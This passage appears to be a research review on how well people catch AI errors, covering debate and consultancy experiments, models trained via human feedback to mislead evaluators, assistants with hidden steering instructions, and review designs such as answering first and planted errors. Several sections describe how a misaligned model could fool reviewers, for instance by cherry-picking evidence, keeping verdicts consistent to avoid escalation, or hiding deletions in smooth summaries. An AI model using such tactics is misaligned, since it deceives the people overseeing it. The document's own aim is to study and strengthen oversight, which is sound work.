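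A judge can also be right fairly often without knowing when to trust her own answer. Judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time but averaged a score of −1.24. They would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the start and stopping there. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

### What a wrong consultant does

These averages combine consultants who were right with consultants who were wrong. Rahman and colleagues reported enough detail to separate the two:

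| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The two effects almost cancel out, which is why consultancy seems to make no difference overall. But consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time, and few organisations would use an AI that bad. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant who was wrong one time in ten, consultancy would raise their accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though they would still choose the wrong answer in most cases where the consultant was wrong.

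The judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Among judges who started out wrong, 75% switched when a consultant argued for the right answer, compared with 51% of judges who started out right and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. Some of that 51% might have switched anyway, because 10% of judges who started out right dropped their answer even after a consultant agreed with them.

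The accuracy of judges who shared the scientific consensus fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. In the Bayesian persuasion model, a careful judge never does worse on average by listening, so these judges probably trusted the consultants more than they deserved.

How often a wrong answer fools people depends on how skillfully it is argued. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 fooled them 13% of the time. The judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because they noticed its clumsy lies. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training in honesty may have made it a poor liar. This result from a 2023 model is therefore a bad guide to how well a current model could mislead people.

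Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness more directly, using AI judges. The judges became less accurate as the researchers selected consultants' arguments more heavily for persuasiveness. In debates, the judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

The mistakes human judges made in Khan and colleagues' experiment suggest why they did better with debates than with consultancies. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to supply that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

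Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics and reasoning about images, with AI judges only. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the answers to argue for. In other cases, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, so its wrong answers were honest errors. It was right in 71% to 88% of these cases, depending on the type of task, but the judges found it equally convincing when it was wrong. In debates, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

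Debate still gave these AI judges mixed results in 2026, compared with answering the question unaided. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. An organisation can't assume that a weaker AI will judge a stronger one's arguments as well as a person would.

### Training a model to win approval

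Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward a model for producing the kinds of wrong answers people approve.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote computer programs. For the stories, they trained one version using a system that imitated human judgements of similar answers, and another using a system that imitated people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

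New human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question, with the full text in front of them, and ten minutes for a program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
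| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

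Training made the models' mistakes harder to notice. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, it argued consistently and supported its mistakes with invented statistics or selective quotations that people found convincing. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but was easier to catch.

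Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct rather than to win approval. When those models were wrong, they misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment. They examined the code and found major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in practice.

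The bugs concern how the models came to behave as they did, though evaluators still approved more of the trained models' mistakes. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore decent evidence that a model *can* produce errors that people find much harder to catch, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes models do so, or of how large the effect is.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers could make the problem worse. Suppose a coding agent can describe the same plan in two ways. A detailed description mentions that the plan will delete some old records, and users approve it 70% of the time. A smooth summary leaves this out, and tired users approve it 95% of the time. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training will favour the smooth summary. Users then see fewer details that might make them stop and think, so they check less, and their approvals become even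 less reliable as a signal for the next round of training.

This loop is untested, and Mitchell and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment. Some evidence supports one link, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. The evidence for another link, from Wen and colleagues, is disputed. The loop would also require developers to train on routine approvals without checking them against anything else. A developer who compared approvals with later outcomes, such as whether users had to restore deleted files, could notice and correct for the problem.

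### Assistants with hidden aims

In experiments on hidden aims, researchers have generally told the AI what aim to pursue. The results therefore show how such an AI could affect people's decisions, but not how likely a model is to develop an aim of its own.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, asked people to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes gave the wrong verdict and a deceptive explanation for it. These explanations increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did, and were more persuasive than honest explanations. People found explanations less credible when the logic was faulty. So an AI's explanation helps if the reviewer can find a flaw in the reasoning, but a well-made false explanation can do more harm than no explanation.

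In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a proposer with its own agenda. They had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an assistant, which in some cases had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, about 62% of people moved towards harmful options after talking to an assistant with the hidden instruction, compared with 36% for a neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. An assistant that also had a list of psychological tactics was no more effective at steering people than one with only the hidden instruction.

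The choices were hypothetical, with little at stake. But the comparison with a neutral assistant matters because some people change their minds after any conversation. In the financial decisions, the hidden aim accounts for roughly 26 of the 62 percentage points.

### Open and covert persuasion

Experiments on political opinion give a better idea of how persuasive current models can be, although political questions often have no right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

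Speed and volume explain much of the advantage. After coaching, the experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that support this explanation. In one large set of experiments, answers rich in facts persuaded people more than answers tailored to them, though another study found that tailoring helped. A reviewer without time to check the details may therefore be worse off with a long, detailed case for approval than with a short one.

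*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also had sizable effects on political behaviour. This makes it harder to dismiss the other results as people saying they agree out of politeness to a researcher.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

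That is reassuring about chatbots that slip political arguments into unrelated conversations, but less reassuring about review, where an AI can argue openly and still hide its motive. A purchasing assistant that secretly favours one supplier can openly argue for that supplier, since its job is to make recommendations. The user has asked for the argument and is paying attention to it. Sabour and colleagues' assistants similarly gave open advice with a hidden aim.

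### Would professional reviewers do better?

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately chose judges who knew less than the expert. A professional reviewer usually has more resources, including the case file, more time and colleagues to consult.

Access to the file should help a lot. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges who could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who saw only a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues also found that AI judges did best when they could read the source. But access isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full story and still approved most of the trained models' mistakes, at least with a three-minute limit. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who did online research became more confident in wrong answers. Reviewers may need to look for evidence against the proposal, because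 the AI has already argued in its favor.

More time should help people use the file. The story questions came from a collection in which most people chose the wrong answer after 45 seconds with the text, while people with no time limit chose the right one. The questions were selected for this pattern, so they exaggerate how much time helps in general. Still, three minutes with a long document is closer to the Kentucky judges' telephone calls than to a careful audit.

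It is harder to tell whether professional knowledge protects reviewers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 27% of consultancies when they were highly confident and in 41% when their confidence was low. An expert who is confident for good reason should be harder to mislead, although in the Pakistani trial planted errors still misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. Political persuasion experiments may exaggerate the danger for professionals, since a voter can't check an opinion on taxes the way a doctor can check a diagnosis against a test result.

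Whether additional reviewers help depends on what they have seen. Khan and colleagues found that combining several human judges' answers raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and to as much as 98% in debates. It also helped in consultancy, but different judges of the same question could have heard consultants arguing for opposite answers, so the combined verdict may have drawn on both sides. Three reviewers who all read the same AI's proposal wouldn't have that advantage. When Khan and colleagues combined repeated judgements by an AI judge, accuracy rose in debates but fell slightly in consultancy.

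Discussing a debate in a group may do little to improve people's accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate were right 63% of the time before a group discussion and 62% of the time afterwards. When the researchers instead combined judges' separate answers by vote, the groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% of the time after it.

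## Tests of changing what reviewers see, and when

In independent-first review, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the proposal. Other designs change the content of the proposal, such as by adding reasons or a confidence figure, or by leaving out the AI's verdict. Most designs that helped people reject wrong proposals also made them reject more of the right ones.

### Answering before the AI

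*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested independent-first review with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. An AI gave a confidence figure for every abnormality and put a red flag beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven of the radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

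When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the abnormality 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. That gap is small for a study of 19 people, but the results near the 60% cutoff are more convincing. The AI flags an abnormality at 60% confidence but not at 59%, although the two mean almost the same thing. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the abnormalities just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Among those who answered first, the jump was 15 points. They hardly ever changed their answers after seeing the output, so most of their jump probably came from the X-rays themselves. Subtracting it from the 28 points leaves about 13 points for the effect of seeing the flag at once.

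The flag had little effect on how often radiologists reported abnormalities that needed urgent treatment. They reported these 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For less serious abnormalities, the figures were 76% and 65%.

Answering first made the radiologists agree less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy on the abnormalities that experts are least likely to dispute was:

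| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

The radiologists who answered first don't seem to have weighed the AI's advice more carefully. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was right more often than they were (94% against 90%), so changing more answers would probably have made them more accurate. Like the loan committees in Colombia, they may have stuck to their first answers.

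Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, so the design didn't slow the radiologists down. But those who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They may also have been less troubled by disagreeing with the AI. When they reported an abnormality that it hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who had seen the AI's output from the start.

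An earlier test found that showing people an algorithm's estimate first did not anchor them to it. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 crowd workers to estimate the chance that an offender would be arrested again within three years. About half saw the algorithm's estimate from the start, and the rest gave their own estimate before seeing it. The final estimates of those who answered first were closer to the algorithm's, differing by an average of 13.3 percentage points compared with 16.1 for the other group. Accuracy was almost identical (57.6% and 57.4%).

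So answering first can reduce or increase an AI's influence, perhaps depending on how easy it is to reconsider. The radiologists had to reopen a finished list of 33 answers, while the crowd workers only had to move one slider. Seeing the gap between their number and the algorithm's may also have prompted the crowd workers to close it.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

In one trial, whether the doctors or a language model answered first affected both the doctors' answers and the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided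 whether to revise.

Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first. When it went second, they averaged 75% on their own first answers and 82% after the AI's input. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors did 8.9% better when the AI went first, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 16%.

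Unlike the veterinary radiologists, many of the doctors who answered first used the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They had more to gain because the AI performed much better than they did. The system also listed its disagreements with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis, which may have made its advice harder to ignore. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors catch more errors.

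Everett and colleagues had told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but it received those answers in the same message as the case. They later checked 58 sampled sessions to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of sessions when the AI went first, without seeing the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it went second. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

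This matters because a doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of questions and be right on 94% of those. If the AI copies the doctor instead, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time, so a doctor who doesn't know about the copying will be much too confident.

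The reviewer and the model therefore need to judge separately. Telling the model to ignore the reviewer's answer isn't enough, so the software should withhold that answer until the model has recorded its own. This would be even more important with a misaligned model, which could use the reviewer's answer to choose which mistakes to endorse and which correct decisions to argue against.

### What answering first costs

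Suppose an AI is wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases and reviewers perform like the veterinary radiologists. If they answer before seeing the AI's proposal, they will get two or three more of those 60 cases right but about 19 more of the other 940 wrong. If every mistake matters equally, answering first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. The radiologists' figures are imprecise, so the true threshold could be quite different, but answering first will tend to reduce accuracy whenever an AI is usually right and reviewers are reluctant to change their minds.

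An organisation might still want the design as protection against a misaligned model, whose few wrong proposals could be the most important ones to catch. Nineteen extra mistakes about minor purchases may be acceptable if the design stops two fraudulent contracts.

The first answers also record what reviewers would have decided without the proposal. For example, a company's staff might change their minds 40 times in a year after seeing an AI's supplier recommendations. If 35 of those changes favour the same supplier, the company has a reason to investigate, even if every recommendation looked sensible by itself.

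These are arguments rather than findings, because the experiments tested the design only against honest mistakes. The design also requires reviewers to have their own information about the case. If they know it only through the AI's summary, the AI has already influenced their first answer. The user of a coding agent can't predict every command it will propose, but could write down which files and data the task should affect before reading the agent's plan.

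### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. This worked in the loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, but much less well in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the dermatology study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one of its experiments, 623 lay people looked at photos of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photos that each person saw. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some people also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

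| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy still improved most with them, because the AI was usually right. They would lower overall accuracy, compared with showing just the answer and confidence, only if the AI were wrong more than about 40% of the time. A company that tested only average accuracy would therefore choose the explanations, even though people did worst with them when the AI was wrong.

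One reason may be how the researchers produced the explanations. One model classified the photo, and a language model then wrote a justification for that classification, whether or not it was correct. For one harmless but unusual mole that the first model had classified as a melanoma, the justification cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little chance of seeing the mistake.

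The researchers also asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Written explanations helped the doctors least. They raised the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnosis by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 25.8 points when the doctors saw only the AI's answer and confidence, although that gap could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely reduced the doctors' accuracy. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu said the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

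The evidence that expertise protected these doctors is weaker than it seems. Their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

This study also varied whether the person or the AI answered first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, but it may have affected how much people deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. That measure is crude, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong answers from the AI. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two photos would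 miss both 78% of the time even without any influence from the AI.

Among specialists, explanations have had small or uncertain effects on accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased doctors' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not clearly improve their accuracy. Explanations that mainly raise confidence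 could make it harder for reviewers to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Making people stop and think

An explanation can't help reviewers who don't think about the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of forcing people to reflect before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 crowd workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, such as rice, and suggested replacing something else.

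Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

Forced reflection reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but they were still much worse at catching the AI's mistakes than people who had never seen its suggestions. Overall accuracy changed little, which implies that forced reflection made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy in those cases at about 67% with forced reflection and 72% without.

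The three forms of reflection worked about equally well, so for crowd workers, much of the benefit of answering first may come from having time to think. A 30-second wait is easier to add to existing software, but it leaves no record of what the reviewer would have decided alone.

The benefit also varied between people. Choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement was much harder. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised success on this full task from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

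Participants found the forced-reflection designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chose the review design its staff preferred could therefore end up with a poor one.

Some of the people who saw the suggestion straight away also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

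### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a design that helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They asked crowd workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

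The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone. It ran up to 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the same verdict. People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, so the researchers sent those to people and let the AI decide the rest.

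Different groups then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the escalated sentences, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than people without help when its hidden verdict was right (79.3% vs. 71.3%), and about as well when it was wrong (64.0% vs. 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

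The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. For example, if the AI finds a page that gives a bridge's opening date as 1932 but misreads the sentence it is checking, a person who sees only the page can still get the answer right. Search results alone made no clear difference, so selecting the relevant passages seems to have been important. Showing opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no clear difference either.

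Confidence figures gave people little protection. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a confidence figure, but no evidence or reasoning, also did significantly worse than people without help. This happened even though the AI's confidence was 62% or lower for all of these sentences and people had read warnings that its verdicts could be wrong. People who saw only the verdict did worse too, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

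Jain and colleagues showed people the evidence-only display for the escalated sentences, combined several people's answers, and let the AI decide the rest. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which was better than the AI alone and better than the 89.3% reached with the same combination when people had no help. In a later round, when people had become better at the task, evidence alone no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that works for new reviewers may therefore need replacing once they gain experience.

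The fact-checker was also built to find the truth. A misaligned model could choose quotations that all support the same conclusion. It could also avoid escalation by giving the same wrong verdict every time, because the system would treat consistent verdicts as a sign of high confidence. Showing evidence without a verdict protects reviewers better if a separate system or the reviewer chooses some of the evidence.

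Hiding the AI's verdict also suits some decisions better than others. A reviewer can check a fact without knowing what the AI concluded, but has to read a coding agent's plan to judge whether to approve it.

### How the designs compare

These results come from different tasks and different kinds of people, so figures cannot be compared across rows. Percentages are the share of correct answers unless otherwise noted in the table.

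| Design | When the proposal is wrong | When the proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, veterinary radiologists (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) | 66%, compared with 62% when they saw the AI's output at once | 94%, compared with 96% |
| Answering first, risk scores (Fogliato and colleagues, 2021) | Not reported separately; overall accuracy unchanged | Not reported separately; overall accuracy unchanged |
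| Doctors answering first (Everett and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured; overall score 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first |
| Written explanations, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for answer and confidence only | Accuracy rises by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 |
| Confidence message added to an explanation (Buçinca and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
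| Forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | 27%, compared with 8% when people saw the suggestion at once | About 67%, compared with 72% (rough calculation) |
| Verdict and confidence only (Jain and colleagues) | Worse than without help | Better than without help |
| Verdict, reasoning and evidence (Jain and colleagues) | Worse than without help | 84% to 86%, compared with 71.3% without help |
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help (could be chance) | 79.3%, compared with 71.3% |

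## Tests of changing the reviewer's workload, effort and checks

Organisations can also leave the proposal as it is and change how much work it takes to disagree, who is responsible for mistakes, how many cases each reviewer sees and whether anyone checks the reviewers. Researchers have tested the first two changes on people reviewing AI proposals. The evidence for planted errors and blind second review comes mostly from visual search, airport security and breast screening. Breaks, rotation and grouped decisions have so far mostly been recommended rather than tested.

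### The cost of saying no

Many review forms let people approve with one click but make them explain a rejection. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this on 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves. About half of the workers also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers scored answers on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

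Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics. So the experiment is evidence that extra effort discourages disagreement, but not that it makes decisions worse on average.

With a better AI, the same effect could raise accuracy while letting more wrong proposals through. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. When rejecting takes one click, reviewers catch 12 of the wrong proposals and mistakenly reject 49 right ones. When they have to write a reason, they catch 10 and mistakenly reject 29. Total mistakes fall from 57 to 39, but two more wrong proposals go through. If a mistaken rejection wastes a few minutes and a mistaken approval could wipe a database, the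 one-click form is better.

Disagreeing often takes more effort than typing a number. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for disagreeing, and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers would accept more of an AI's recommendations if rejecting one meant extra paperwork. Salerno and colleagues point out that AI agents can add to this effort by looking for another way to do the task after a user refuses permission. One refusal may therefore lead to several more requests.

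An organisation could make approving take as much effort as rejecting by asking for a short reason for approvals too. This is untested, and tired reviewers might just paste in the AI's own explanation. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which figures are wrong and another correct them.

More effort won't help reviewers who lack the knowledge to spot an error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the task's definitions, even though every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom.

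### Sceptical reviewers

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than age or sex did.

But the mix of cases favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so they might do worse than others with an AI that is usually right. Choosing sceptical reviewers makes most sense when a rare wrong approval would be very harmful.

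Some workers saw three correct figures from the AI at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no clear difference to how well they handled the remaining seven. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a model behaving well at first to earn trust, though three answers is a very short record.

### Bonuses and blame

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect. The workers may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought the bonus too small or too unlikely to be worth extra effort. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave if they could lose a job or face a lawsuit.

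*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested rules about who is responsible for errors. Each of 96 doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could then revise their own diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group worked under what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders of accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group had no special rule.

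| Rule | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Accuracy was lower under equal responsibility, which could be due to chance, but those doctors' confidence was clearly a worse indicator of whether they were right. Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 21.

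That is a large gain from a few lines of text, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

Each group had only 24 doctors, the cases were invented and nobody could be held to account. The groups also saw differently worded prompts before giving a final answer, so the wording may have mattered more than the division of responsibility. Doctors under the equal and dynamic rules agreed with the AI more often and revised more of their answers, but the two groups differed greatly in accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made doctors less careful, but they didn't measure this. They also don't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial can't show which rule helps doctors catch errors.

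The Kentucky results suggested that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame. If so, holding reviewers accountable for bad approvals should make them more independent. The trial gives little support to that idea, but it was a weak test because the blame was imaginary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different change, barring anyone who benefits from a proposal's approval from reviewing it.

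### Planted errors

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into some of the images and tells officers when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must do more training. An organisation could plant known errors among an AI's proposals in the same way to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from approval logs.

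Planted errors might also raise the catch rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people find a smaller share of them, decide sooner that a bag is safe and look at fewer objects. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each one. False alarms stayed rare. In a harder version with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

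The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for both Ts and Os but saw only one of the letters in the planted displays, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a company plants wrong prices, its reviewers may get no better at noticing a biased choice of supplier. This seriously limits planted errors as a defence against a misaligned model, because an organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

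The experiments also planted so many targets that a quarter of the displays shown to students contained a T. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works by making targets seem more common. An organisation whose AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 proposals would have to add about 307 planted errors to reach the same rate. Far fewer would be enough to measure the share of errors reviewers catch, but might not increase it.

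None of these experiments involved AI proposals. Anthropic's study showed each tester only one planted error, a dangerous command, so it measured attention but didn't test whether regular planted errors improve it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining.

They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance. The results would often be too noisy for that, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors on average could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 planted ones by chance.

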